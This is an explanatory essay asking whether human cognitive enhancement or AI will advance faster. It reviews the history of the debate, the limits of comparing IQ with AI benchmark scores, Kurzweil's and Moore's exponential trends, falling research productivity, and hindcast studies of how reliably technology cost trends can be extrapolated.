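# Human Cognitive Enhancement or Artificial Intelligence: Which Will Advance Faster, and How Far Exponential Trends Can Be Trusted

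## What would it mean for human enhancement to outpace AI?

Cognitive enhancement is any intervention that raises a healthy person's mental ability above what it would otherwise be. Artificial intelligence (AI) is the building of machines that do work that requires intelligence when people do it. Since the 1950s, writers have compared the two as ways to solve problems that people today cannot, and some researchers who fear very capable AI hope that much smarter people will arrive in time to handle it. Forecasts of which will advance faster usually rest on trends, above all on the claim that technology improves exponentially, so judging these forecasts requires deciding how far to trust such trends.

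The proposed methods of enhancement work in different ways. Drugs would sharpen attention, memory or alertness by changing the brain's chemistry. Training means practising memory, reasoning or some mental technique in the hope that the gains carry over to other work. Implants, usually brain–computer interfaces, read signals from the brain or send signals to it. They would give people a faster connection to a computer or, more speculatively, to another brain. In embryo selection, parents using in vitro fertilisation choose which embryo to implant by its polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small estimated effects of many genetic variants. Gene editing would change such variants directly, in an embryo, in the cells that become eggs and sperm, or in an adult brain.

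In *Cognitive Enhancement*, Bostrom and Sandberg define enhancement more broadly, to include improvements to information processing outside the head. A search engine then counts as enhancement, and they judge that computing has so far done more for people's ability to process information than anything biological. This definition complicates the comparison, since some of the gains in human enhancement come from the same machines as the gains in AI.

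The size of the enhancement also matters, since a pill that helps a tired student through an exam has little bearing on whether enhancement outpaces AI. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, in an overview of methods on the forum LessWrong, sets the goal at many people seven standard deviations above the mean in cognitive ability. By his estimate, about one person in a billion is six standard deviations above the mean and about one in a trillion is seven, which is rarer than the ability of anyone alive. He sets the goal this high because he thinks making AI safe requires solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the time available. Here, "strong enhancement" means enhancement large enough to produce many people at or beyond the top of today's range.

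### From amplifiers to the intelligence explosion

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby dismissed the biological route in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956). He started from a chart of adult IQ (intelligence quotient) scores, on which the average person scores 100, few people score above 150 and nobody scores above 200. He compared this with the problem of the Romans, who had heavy loads to lift and might have thought of breeding stronger slaves. Watt's steam engine eventually solved that problem, and a modern workman commands a thousand horsepower while supplying about a tenth of one himself. Ashby calculated that an amplifier with the same ratio for thought would let a brain-worker bring an IQ of a million to his problems.

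Ashby's mechanism was selection. He held that solving a problem means picking the right answer out of all the possible ones, and that a small choice can set off a much larger one. In his example, a man hesitates between two plumbers, Brown and Green. Settling on Green is a one-bit choice, but the secretary who then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a choice of 15.6 bits. In his textbook of the same year, *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, a thermostat plays the secretary's role. Correcting the temperature of a water bath 100 times a day takes 36,500 yes-or-no decisions a year, while designing a thermostat to do it might take 1,000, an amplification of about 36. In both cases something other than the person does most of the selecting, so in today's terms Ashby was arguing for AI and against enhancement.

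In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) wanted to increase people's ability to approach a complex problem, understand it and find solutions. He doubted that raw intelligence was the main limit for most people, so he wanted to improve the whole system of a trained person working with artifacts, language and methods. He imagined an architect at a three-foot-wide screen, with a computer "clerk" that redraws a hillside as he excavates it and calculates that one window will dazzle drivers between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. Engelbart also proposed making the quickest gains first, then using the improved thinking to find the next ones.

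That feedback is more dramatic when machines supply all of it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the statistician Irving John Good wrote that once a machine is good enough to design a better one, an "explosion" will occur and people will hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966) gives the fuller argument. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought this machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century, but it did not.

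In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain. He grouped networks and interfaces as "intelligence amplification" and guessed that this would be much easier than AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. He wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based those dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which he said drives every route except the biological one, for which he gave no trend.

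### Level, speed and research capacity

The claim that enhancement will outpace AI could mean that enhanced people will reach a given level of ability before any machine does. It could also mean that human ability will rise by more each year than machine ability, or that enhancement will add more than AI does to the world's research capacity, the total amount of scientific work that people and machines do.

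A hypothetical case shows how enhancement can be ahead of AI on one of these measures and behind on another. Suppose an ordinary researcher scores 100 on a scale of ability, and nobody below 130 can solve a certain problem. Over ten years, a course of treatment raises 1,000 people from 100 to 130, or three points a year. The best machine starts at 20 and gains eight points a year, so it reaches 100 after ten years and needs almost four more years to reach 130. The treated people reach 130 first, even though the machine improves faster throughout. But AI adds more research capacity over the ten years. If each treated person does the work of ten ordinary researchers, the treatment adds the equivalent of 9,000 researchers. The machine by then matches only one ordinary researcher, but its owners can copy it, and 50,000 copies add the equivalent of 50,000 researchers, even though none of them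 can solve the hard problem.

The result can also reverse. In *Three Ways to Advance Science*, Bostrom (2008) imagined a cheap, safe drug that improves general mental performance by 1%. Individual users would barely notice, but across the world's 10 million scientists, the drug would speed up science by roughly as much as adding 100,000 scientists. If this drug replaces the intensive treatment in the comparison, enhancement adds twice as much research as the 50,000 copies do, but the machine reaches 130 first because no scientist comes near it.

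Bostrom's calculation generously assumes that output rises in proportion to measured performance, and that another 100,000 scientists would find as much to do as the existing ones. The drug also gives scientists this 1% improvement only once, whereas the number of machine copies can keep growing with the hardware. Still, the calculation shows why a small improvement in many people can matter as much as a large improvement in a few. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, call human capital a major input to scientific progress.

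Which meaning of "outpace" matters depends on the purpose. Benson-Tilsen's hope depends on the level of ability individuals reach, since a billion people who each lack the ability to solve the philosophical problem may never solve it together. A government that wants more medical discoveries should care about research capacity.

### Why IQ and benchmark scores do not convert

IQ ranks people rather than measuring an amount of intelligence, so the invented case relied on a scale that does not exist. Test designers convert raw scores to fit a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, which puts about two-thirds of people between 85 and 115 and about 2% above 130. A score of 130 therefore shows where a person ranks, not that they have 30% more ability than someone who scores 100. The step from 100 to 115 may not be as large a gain in ability as the step from 130 to 145.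 Ashby's IQ of a million treats a rank as a quantity that can be multiplied. Benson-Tilsen's seven standard deviations would be an IQ of 205, a score that about one person in a trillion would reach, and no population that large has ever existed.

Rankings also fail to show progress that everyone shares. Raw IQ test scores in many countries rose during the twentieth century by the equivalent of about three IQ points a decade (the Flynn effect), but the average IQ stays at 100 because test designers reset it with each revision. If a drug raised everyone's scores equally, the next revision would erase that gain too.

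An AI benchmark, by contrast, is a fixed set of tasks, and the score is usually the share that a model solves. The score depends on which tasks the designers chose, and it cannot exceed 100%, even if the model could also solve harder tasks. If a model goes from 40% to 80% on a set of mathematics problems, there is no way to convert that gain into IQ points.

IQ tests may be a poor way to compare machines with people, though they are an obvious choice. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) considers taking the scores at face value, so that a machine that scores 130 would count as equal in intelligence to a person who scores 130. But a rise from 50 to 55 might be a large advance for a machine, even though it looks very small on the human scale. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025) concludes that these tests have no validity for machines,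 because language models train on text that includes many similar tests and the material behind them, and so could score highly from memory alone. A similar problem arises when people have machines to help them. Vinge remarked in 1993 that a PhD with a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test in existence.

Psychologists have a formal condition for when scores from two groups are comparable, and *Position* (2025), a paper against testing AI with human tests, applies it to language models. The condition is measurement invariance:

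F(X | ξ = y, g) = F(X | ξ = y)

X stands for the answers, ξ for the hidden trait the test is meant to measure, y for an amount of that trait and g for the group, human or machine. Test-takers with the same amount of the trait must show the same pattern of answers, whichever group they belong to. One can check this by fitting the same statistical model to human and machine answers and comparing the fitted values. The paper reports that a personality test failed this requirement, which is a reason for caution about ability tests but doesn't prove that they all fail.

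Some researchers are still trying to build a common scale for people and machines. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that even large international school tests under-represent the diversity of the world's population, so "human-level" often means the level of an unrepresentative sample. It also raises the objection that difficulty may work too differently in people and machines for a shared scale to be realistic. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for almost everyone but trivial for a calculator. A practical alternative is to compare something countable instead of "ability", such as whether a stated problem has been solved or how long a stated piece of research takes.

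### Exponential growth, doubling times and S-curves

A countable quantity, unlike a rank, can also grow by a percentage. Growth is exponential when that percentage is constant per unit of time. A quantity with a doubling time of T years multiplies by 2 to the power t/T after t years. Over 20 years, it grows about 1,000-fold if it doubles every 2 years (about 41% a year), but only twofold if it takes 20 years to double (about 3.5% a year).

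| Years | Doubling every 2 years | Same start, with a ceiling of 1,000 | Doubling every 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 1.4 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 2 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 2.8 |

On an ordinary chart, the fast series looks flat for years and then rises too steeply to fit. A logarithmic scale fixes this by giving every tenfold increase the same height, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 100 to 1,000. Exponential growth then appears as a straight line, which forecasters can extend into the future. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is the best-known claim that technology in general follows such a line or even curves above it.

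A shorter doubling time can overcome a large head start within decades. If enhanced people began with 100 times the research output of machines, by some measure, and their output doubled every 20 years while the machines' doubled every 2, the machines would catch up in about 15 years. With a lead of 1,000 times, it would take about 22 years.

The same arithmetic makes exponential forecasts relatively insensitive to errors in their starting point. Vinge described a 1992 workshop where a minority of participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the human brain's power. Another minority conjectured that they might be short by a factor of ten billion. With a 2-year doubling time, the first gap takes 20 years to close and the second takes 66, a modest difference for estimates that differ by a factor of ten million. An error in the doubling time matters more, because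 changing it from 2 years to 4 doubles both waits.

All this assumes that growth stays exponential. Many things that grow exponentially at first follow an S-curve, or logistic curve, on which growth slows and levels off at a ceiling. Bacteria in a dish, for example, multiply until food runs short. The third column of the table shows such a curve. After ten years it stands at 31, against 32 for the unlimited series, a gap that few real measurements would reveal. Growth per year peaks at the inflection point, which comes at half the ceiling, just before year 20. By then the percentage growth rate has dropped to half its starting value. After thirty years the two series differ by a factor of more than 30. Vinge himself wrote that if brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of the workshop believed, hardware curves might begin to level off in the early 2000s, because people would be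 unable to automate the design work that kept them rising.

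## Do technologies improve exponentially?

A technology that follows an S-curve stops improving at its ceiling, but a different technology may then take over the same job. Kurzweil (2001) argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* that this succession keeps progress exponential. He accepted that any one "paradigm", meaning a method such as shrinking the transistors on a chip, grows exponentially only until it exhausts its potential and engineers switch to another. He expected exponential growth to continue across these switches because better tools help people make the next generation of tools. A technology that gives more for its cost also attracts more money, which raises the growth rate itself. He called this "double" exponential growth and held that it applies to all technology, although he could measure it most precisely in information technologies.

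Ray Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade, so that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Smooth doubling gives about 14,800 years. Applying each decade's final rate to the whole decade gives 20,460, close to his figure. A bigger problem is that "progress" has no unit here, so nobody can check these figures. His forecasts for particular dates are easier to check. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, cites two: an AI that can do everything a human can by 2029, and human intelligence multiplied a billionfold by merging with machines by 2045.

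Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 well-known calculators and computers from the whole twentieth century. For each one, he plotted how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, adjusted for inflation. The series spans four changes of technology, from the electromechanical calculators of the 1890 US census to relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and then integrated circuits. By his reading, speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to follow.

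He also listed DNA sequencing, computer memory, wireless communication and the number of machines on the internet. The internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years during the 1980s, when hardly anyone noticed, and from 20 million to 80 million in two years a decade later. But those figures measure adoption, which can't keep growing once there are no new users left.

The history of computing is good evidence that one technology can replace another without breaking a trend. It is much weaker evidence about technology in general, because Kurzweil picked examples that had improved fast. Airliners, by contrast, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. A fairer sample would include technologies regardless of how fast they improved, as researchers have tried to do with cost data on 66 technologies.

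### Which Moore's law?

Moore's law, the most famous exponential trend, is hard to define. Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* traces how its meaning drifted. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of components on the chip with the lowest cost per component had doubled every year, and he predicted it would reach 65,000 by 1975. He was working from five plotted points, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*.

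When Moore reviewed his forecast in 1975, he counted components on the most complex chip instead of the chip with the lowest cost per component. He calculated that chips had become 20 times larger and their components 32 times denser, which together explain a 640-fold increase. To reach 64,000 components, he attributed a further factor of 100 to "circuit and device cleverness". Tuomi points out that Moore's example chip held only 16,384 bits. Moore also lengthened the expected doubling time to two years. The popular figure of 18 months came later, and Moore denied ever giving it. Other writers later applied Moore's law to processing power, then to the power of whole computers, then to the price of computing power.

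Over four decades, doubling every year gives about 100 million times as much growth as doubling every three years. Tuomi tested the popular version of Moore's law, a doubling every 18 months, on Intel's processors, which went from 2,250 transistors in 1971 to 42 million in 2000. That rate predicts about 1.4 billion more transistors than the 2000 processor had. He also found that the doubling time varied. It was about 22 months in the first decade, closer to 33 months after the 80386 chip, and 54 months across the Pentium, Pentium Pro and Pentium II.

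Tuomi's own endpoints give an average doubling time of just over 24 months over the 29 years, very near Moore's revised figure, so his conclusion that Moore's law "never was valid" goes too far. The evidence does refute the 18-month version, and it shows that growth can be much slower for a decade even when the long-run average fits the law. People choosing the data also have some freedom over dates. A 16-kilobit memory chip can be dated to 1976, when it became available, or to perhaps 1983, when its sales peaked.

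Tuomi's complaint about transistors does little to weaken Kurzweil's argument, which concerns the price of computation over a century. Kurzweil had argued in 2001, before Tuomi wrote, that speed per unit cost was a better measure than transistor counts because it reflects every kind of design improvement. It is still unclear whether the doubling time would shrink from three years to one if different machines were chosen, or if they were assigned to different years.

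### Milestones and the complexity brake

Kurzweil's claim covers periods long before computers. He argued that the first steps in the evolution of life took billions of years, the major changes of the Cambrian period tens of millions, and the first human technologies tens of thousands, while new paradigms now take only a few years. His 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, charts such milestones from 15 separate lists, partly to answer the suspicion that he had chosen them to fit his claim.

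The physicist Theodore Modis, who had assembled those lists for his own study of the growth of complexity, objected that choosing milestones is subjective and found that an S-curve near its inflection point also described the data. Using many lists does not remove the problem if their compilers all look back from the present. A historian today might give farming one entry but list the personal computer and the web separately. Someone compiling a list in 1900 could have separated the telegraph from the telephone and found history accelerating towards 1900.

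Kurzweil conceded part of this in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*. He agreed that extending the straight line on a chart with a logarithmic time axis is invalid, and wrote that those charts show only that there has been acceleration. He recommended a linear time axis for any forecast. Changing the axis makes the extrapolation mathematically valid, but it doesn't change which events are on the chart.

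A different objection is that knowledge gets harder to extend. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves called this the "complexity brake" in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They argued that the deeper researchers go into a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more they have to complicate their theories, which makes progress in understanding the brain irregular. Since they thought human-level software would need a deep scientific understanding of cognition, they expected the singularity to be very far off. They granted that the brain's complexity is finite.

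Kurzweil (2011) complained in *Kurzweil responds* that Allen had ignored the arguments in the 2005 book. His main reply was that the brain's design has to fit in the genome, which he put at about 50 million bytes once compressed, so the brain must contain much repetition. But the length of instructions is a poor guide to how hard their result is to understand. A few lines of code can produce behaviour that takes years to analyse, and researchers must also understand the cells and proteins through which the genome works.

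The complexity brake has proved a poor forecast about AI. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lists three routes to the necessary software in Allen's argument: understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or building something equivalent from scratch. Language models were built by the third route, with little help from neuroscience. Most proposals for strong enhancement can't bypass the brain in this way, because they involve changing a living brain, which requires knowing what the change will do.

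Progress on a problem can slow if its later steps are harder than its early ones. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) contrasts the sequencing of the human genome, which did not get harder towards the end, with speech recognition, where each gain in accuracy took more work than the last. Faster tools directly speed up work like sequencing, but in work like speech recognition the growing difficulty can cancel out the benefit of better tools.

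### Output and input

Every trend so far has measured a technology's output, such as transistors per chip or tonnes of wheat per hectare. The input is what people spend to improve the technology, chiefly researchers' time and money. Output can grow at a steady percentage rate while input also grows, and a chart of output alone will not show the growth in input.

Kurzweil's own model includes such an input. He let V stand for computing power per dollar and W for knowledge of how to build computers. Power is proportional to knowledge, and knowledge accumulates in proportion to power:

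V = cW and dW/dt = kV

Together these give ordinary exponential growth at the rate ck. To explain why the growth rate had risen, he added spending on computing, N, which grows exponentially at its own rate g:

dW/dt = kNV, so V(t) = V₀ exp[(ckN₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1)]

That is a double exponential, an exponential inside another one. (The solution printed in the essay is slightly wrong because its exponent grows only with the square of time, but the formula he fitted to the data has the right shape.) All the acceleration comes from N, so if spending stops growing, the model reduces to a plain exponential. Even the plain exponential assumes that k stays constant, meaning that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much is already known.

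There were early signs that it would not stay constant. According to Tuomi, Moore reported in 1979 that the labour needed to design integrated circuits was growing exponentially. With wage inflation, design costs were doubling every two years and overtaking manufacturing costs.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured the effect across several fields in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They started from an identity:

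growth rate of output = research productivity × number of researchers

For each field, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" measures output and estimates research effort. Because spending rises with wages, it divides research budgets by the pay of highly skilled workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. Research productivity is the growth rate of output divided by this number.

Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This growth rate of about 35% a year held roughly steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers rose 18-fold. Each researcher in 2014 therefore contributed about one-eighteenth as much to the growth rate as one in 1971, a fall in research productivity of about 6.8% a year.

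The paper found the same pattern in farming. Research on improving corn and soybean seed rose more than 20-fold between 1969 and 2009, while yields kept rising at about the same pace as before. In medicine, research effort on new drugs rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2015, and the number of drugs approved per unit of effort fell to about a fifth of its earlier level. The years of life saved from cancer and heart disease per clinical trial or publication also generally fell.

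A simple model shows how much the extra effort matters. Suppose each doubling of chip density takes about 15% more work than the one before, which matches the figures for chips. The table compares the results if effort grows by 6.8% a year with the results if it stays at its starting level.

| Years | Research effort, if growing | Chip density with growing effort | Chip density with fixed effort |
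|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 32 | 14 |
| 20 | 3.9 | 1,024 | 80 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 32,768 | 290 |
| 40 | 15 | 1 million | 810 |

With fixed effort, density still rises 800-fold in 40 years, but the growth is no longer exponential, and density ends up about 1,300 times lower than if effort had kept growing. The number of researchers cannot double every decade forever, because the population grows far more slowly, so research effort can keep growing at that rate only if machines or enhanced people do more of the research.

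These results depend on measuring research productivity as percentage growth per researcher. A doubling in 2014 added far more transistors than a doubling in 1971, so productivity rose sharply if measured as transistors added per researcher. The estimates of effort are also rough, because firms do not report which research went into denser chips. But the estimated rise is 18-fold, so effort would have grown a lot even if that figure is well off. Anyone extending a percentage trend therefore has to ask whether its inputs can keep growing too.

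### How the choice of metric makes an exponential

Transistor counts are a poor measure of useful speed. Tuomi gives the example of Intel's Celeron processor, which had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998. A version released a couple of months later had 19 million, because Intel had moved memory from a separate chip onto the processor. This raised the count by a factor of about 2.5 but did not make programs run 2.5 times faster. Clock speed, on the other hand, can understate improvement. Intel's early 8088 processor took an average of 12 clock cycles to carry out one instruction, whereas processors of the early 2000s could carry out three or more in a single cycle.

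The same results can look exponential on one scale and nearly flat on another. Suppose a speech recogniser gets 90% of words right, then 99% a few years later, then 99.9% after the same interval again. Its error rate has fallen exponentially, by a factor of ten each time, while its accuracy has risen by nine percentage points and then by only 0.9. The first improvement may matter more to someone dictating letters, but the second might matter just as much to someone who needs to leave the system unsupervised.

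The cost of genome sequencing has fallen faster than that of most technologies. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing one human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and around $1,000 in the late 2010s, a fall by a factor of 100,000. Life expectancy in the United States rose by about two years over the same period. The comparison shows that the falling cost of sequencing is not a measure of health gained. It does not prove that sequencing has done little for health, because life expectancy responds slowly and depends on much besides genetics. To turn a sequence into a treatment, researchers still have to work out what the genes do and test a drug on patients, and cheaper sequencing does little to shorten a trial.

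### Five tests for an exponential claim

Much of the disagreement about exponential growth comes down to a few checks that anyone can make:

1. Did the forecaster choose the metric before seeing the trend?
2. How many doublings does the record contain?
3. Are the inputs growing too, and can they continue to?
4. Is there a known ceiling?
5. Does the metric track the goal?

Kurzweil's forecast that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain by about 2023 is specific enough to put through all five. He estimated the brain's capacity at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection.

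He chose both the metric and the 49 machines after the fact, so the good fit to the twentieth century is weaker evidence than it seems. But he had fixed the metric by 2001, so the years since then are a real test. The record is long, and his fitted formula implies about 48 doublings between 1900 and 2000. There is much less evidence that the doubling time is shortening. That claim is based on comparing three periods, and the forecast depends on the fastest period's rate continuing. Starting from his figure for 2000, doubling every year reaches the brain's capacity almost exactly in 2023, while doubling every two years falls short by a factor of nearly 3,000 by then.

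The inputs were growing, as Kurzweil's own model assumed and as Bloom and his colleagues later measured. Kurzweil also expected transistors to reach a physical limit by 2019, when they would be only a few atoms across, but the slowdown began earlier. Transistor density doubled every 2.2 years only until 2002, according to the data in Soft Machines' *Moore's Law, past and future*. The roboticist Brooks, writing before 2019, declared the law over after fifty years in *The End of Moore's Law*. The nanotube circuits that Kurzweil hoped would come next have not replaced silicon.

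In 2023 a leading graphics card for home computers, Nvidia's RTX 4090, had a list price of $1,599 and could do about 8 × 10¹³ standard arithmetic operations per second. Per dollar, that is about 400 times less than the forecast. Neural networks can use less precise arithmetic, which narrows the gap to between 10 and 100 times. A gap of 400 times would make the forecast less than nine years late if computing per dollar still doubled every year, but more than seventeen years late if it doubled every two years.

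The metric does worst on the last test. Kurzweil wanted to know when machines would match human intelligence, and he himself wrote that enough hardware was necessary but not sufficient. Even a perfect forecast of the price of computing would have left out the time needed to write the software.

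## How far ahead can an exponential trend be trusted?

Measuring how wrong extrapolations usually are takes many forecasts for many technologies, not one late forecast such as Kurzweil's for 2023. Waiting for the results of new forecasts would take decades, so researchers use hindcasting, which means applying a forecasting method to the early part of an old record and checking the forecast against the rest. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) does this for the costs of dozens of technologies.

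### What 66 cost records look like

Cost trends differ widely among energy technologies. The inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three over 150 years without any trend. Electricity from US nuclear plants became two or three times more expensive. The price of solar modules, which first found a practical use in the same decade as nuclear power, fell 2,330-fold, from about $1,910 per watt in 1956 to $0.82 in 2013 (both in 2013 dollars).

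Farmer and Lafond gathered 66 such series, mostly from a database at the Santa Fe Institute, choosing technologies mainly by whether data were available. They described each series by its drift and volatility. Drift is the average yearly change in the natural logarithm of cost, so a drift of −0.50 multiplies the cost by e^(−0.50), or about 0.61, each year. Volatility is the standard deviation of those yearly changes.

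| Technology | Drift per year | Typical yearly change in cost | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | −0.84 | −57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | −0.58 | −44% | 14 months |
| Transistors | −0.50 | −39% | 17 months |
| Polyester fibre | −0.12 | −11% | 6 years |
| Solar modules | −0.10 | −10% | 7 years |
| Nuclear electricity | +0.13 | +14% | doubles in 5 years |

The gap in the middle of the table also appears in the full collection. Apart from the three fast technologies shown, only memory chips and laser diodes had a drift below −0.12. Everything else that improved, including 39 chemicals and metals, got cheaper by about 11% a year or less. Exponential improvement is therefore common, but improvement as fast as computing's is rare and, in this collection, almost confined to computing.

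Farmer and Lafond then dropped 13 series whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount, among them nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, US corn and refined sugar. That left 53. The choice is reasonable for a study of how technologies improve, but it means the results apply only to technologies already known to be getting cheaper. A forecaster can't use them to estimate the odds that a new technology will get cheaper at all, and one in five of the original series did not clearly do so.

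The selection also used each technology's whole record. A forecaster in 1970 could not have known to exclude nuclear power, so hindcasts without it are somewhat easier than real forecasting was. Farmer and Lafond found that their results barely changed when they removed a random half of the 53 series, but that check can't show how including the missing 13 would have changed them. The 13 were not all failures, since some had records of only nine or ten years, too short for a small improvement to stand out from the noise.

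### Why the errors grow

Most earlier studies fitted a straight line to the logarithm of cost and treated each year's departure from the line as passing noise. Suppose a fire at a large factory raises the price of a chemical by 10%. On the straight-line view, next year's price should return to the line. Farmer and Lafond instead used a random walk with drift, in which next year's fall starts from the new, higher price:

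y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is the drift, and n(t) is that year's shock, a random number whose standard deviation, K, is the volatility. Shocks accumulate because nothing pulls the cost back to its earlier trend.

The forecast assumes that the average yearly change over the last m years will continue for τ more years. That average depends only on the first and last values, because the values in between cancel out, so an unusual final year skews the whole forecast.

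Two things can then go wrong. The τ future shocks each have variance K², and together they add τK². The estimated drift is also slightly off. As an average of m noisy changes it has variance K²/m, and the forecast multiplies the mistake by τ, which multiplies its variance by τ². Adding the two gives:

variance of the error ≈ K²(τ + τ²/m)

The terms are equal when τ = m. Someone forecasting further ahead than the length of the record should therefore worry more about having the wrong slope than about future luck. With five yearly changes and a 20-year horizon, the slope accounts for four-fifths of the variance. (The full version also allows for K being an estimate. It replaces the normal bell curve with Student's t distribution, which has fatter tails when m is small.)

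### Six thousand forecasts of the past

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from every possible year in each of the 53 records. For each starting year, they estimated drift and volatility from the previous five yearly changes, then forecast every later year up to 20 years ahead. This gave 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated volatility so that they could pool errors from technologies as different as milk and memory chips.

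The errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the average squared error was about twice what the plain random walk allows, far more than chance could explain. The likely reason is that good and bad years tend to come in runs, so shocks reinforce each other instead of cancelling. Farmer and Lafond added a parameter, θ, for the fraction of each year's shock that carries over into the next. With θ = 0.63, the model matched both the growth of the errors and their distribution.

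They chose 0.63 because it made the errors match, so the match is partly built in. The match is still informative because one number had to fit 20 horizons at once. But when they estimated θ directly from the individual series, the average was only about 0.25, which was inconsistent with the pooled errors. Something besides the carry-over, perhaps drifts that change over time, may be inflating the errors. Whatever the cause, the larger value is safer for forecasting.

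Success here means only that the error bars had about the right width; the forecasts themselves could still be inaccurate. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were not significantly too optimistic or too pessimistic, but beyond that, progress was somewhat slower than forecast. Errors kept shrinking as the estimation window grew to 16 years, the longest that the main test used. If drifts changed often, the older data would have made the forecasts worse.

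The 6,391 forecasts provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they overlap and because long records produce far more of them than short ones. US milk prices, with 79 years of data, supply 1,270, or a fifth of the total, though giving every technology equal weight did not change the results much. Only nine of the 53 records are long enough for even one 20-year forecast based on five yearly changes. The five fast technologies, the closest precedents for AI, supply about 1,040 forecasts, nearly all from transistors and memory chips.

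Another finding matters for anyone who puts faith in a fast trend. Faster-improving technologies were also more volatile, and a straight-line fit gives:

K ≈ 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly rate of improvement)

A technology that improves by 0.10 a year in logarithmic terms typically has a volatility of about 0.10, while one that improves by 0.50 has a volatility of about 0.40. Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect faster improvement to come with higher volatility. They suggested that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement amplifies fluctuations. The five fast technologies strongly influence the fitted line, but the relationship also appears on a logarithmic scale, where they carry less weight.

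### Forecasting ten years ahead

The paper's figures for individual technologies let us calculate how far a forecast can be trusted. Transistors have a drift of −0.50, a volatility of 0.24 and 37 yearly changes. Over ten years, the median forecast is a fall by a factor of e^5, or about 150. The formula gives a standard error of 0.24 × √(10 + 100/37), or 0.86. Multiplying this by 2.03, the Student's t value for a 95% range, gives 1.73, and e^1.73 is a little under 6. The range therefore runs from a fall by a factor of about 25 to a fall by a factor of about 900.

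| | Median ten-year fall | 95% range, plain random walk | 95% range, with θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar modules | 2.7-fold | 0.9 to 8 | 0.6 to 12 |
| Transistors | 150-fold | 26 to 840 | 14 to 1,500 |
| DNA sequencing | 4,400-fold | 1.8 to 11 million | 0.13 to 150 million |

A figure below 1 means that the cost rises. DNA sequencing has a volatility of 0.83 and only 12 yearly changes, so the plain version's range includes a fall of less than twofold in ten years. In the version that better matches the hindcasts, the range runs from 0.13, which means a price about eight times higher, to 150 million, and is so wide that it is almost uninformative.

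A large error in a forecast's level can be a modest error in its date, as with the guesses about the brain's power at Vinge's workshop. With θ = 0.63, the transistor forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten either way, but at the usual pace a tenfold change takes less than five years. The solar forecast has a narrower range, about 4.4-fold either way, but that much progress in solar takes almost 15 years.

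### What happened to the price of sequencing

The sequencing series in the paper ends in October 2013, so later data can test whether its trend continued. The series comes from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), which tracked costs at the sequencing centres it funded. Wetterstrand, of the institute, and LoTempio describe its history in *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*.

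The cost of sequencing a human genome fell from $95 million in September 2001 to $7.1 million in October 2007, on machines that used the method of the original Human Genome Project. In January 2008 the sequencing centres switched to machines that read huge numbers of short fragments in parallel. The cost dropped 21-fold in the year to October 2008 and stood at $7,743 by October 2011. The decline then stalled, and Grant reported in *Price Drop for Sequencing Slows* that the cost had risen by 12% between April and October 2012. Grant also quoted the parasitologist Neil Hall: "No new doors will be opened by cheaper, faster sequencing." The cost later fell by two-thirds in three months of 2015, when a new generation of machines came into use.

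The table compares later prices with the median forecast from October 2013, which is in 2013 dollars.

| Date | Price per genome | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|
| October 2013 | $5,096 | (start) |
| October 2015 | $1,245 | $950 |
| November 2019 | $989 | $31 |
| May 2022 | $562 | $4 |
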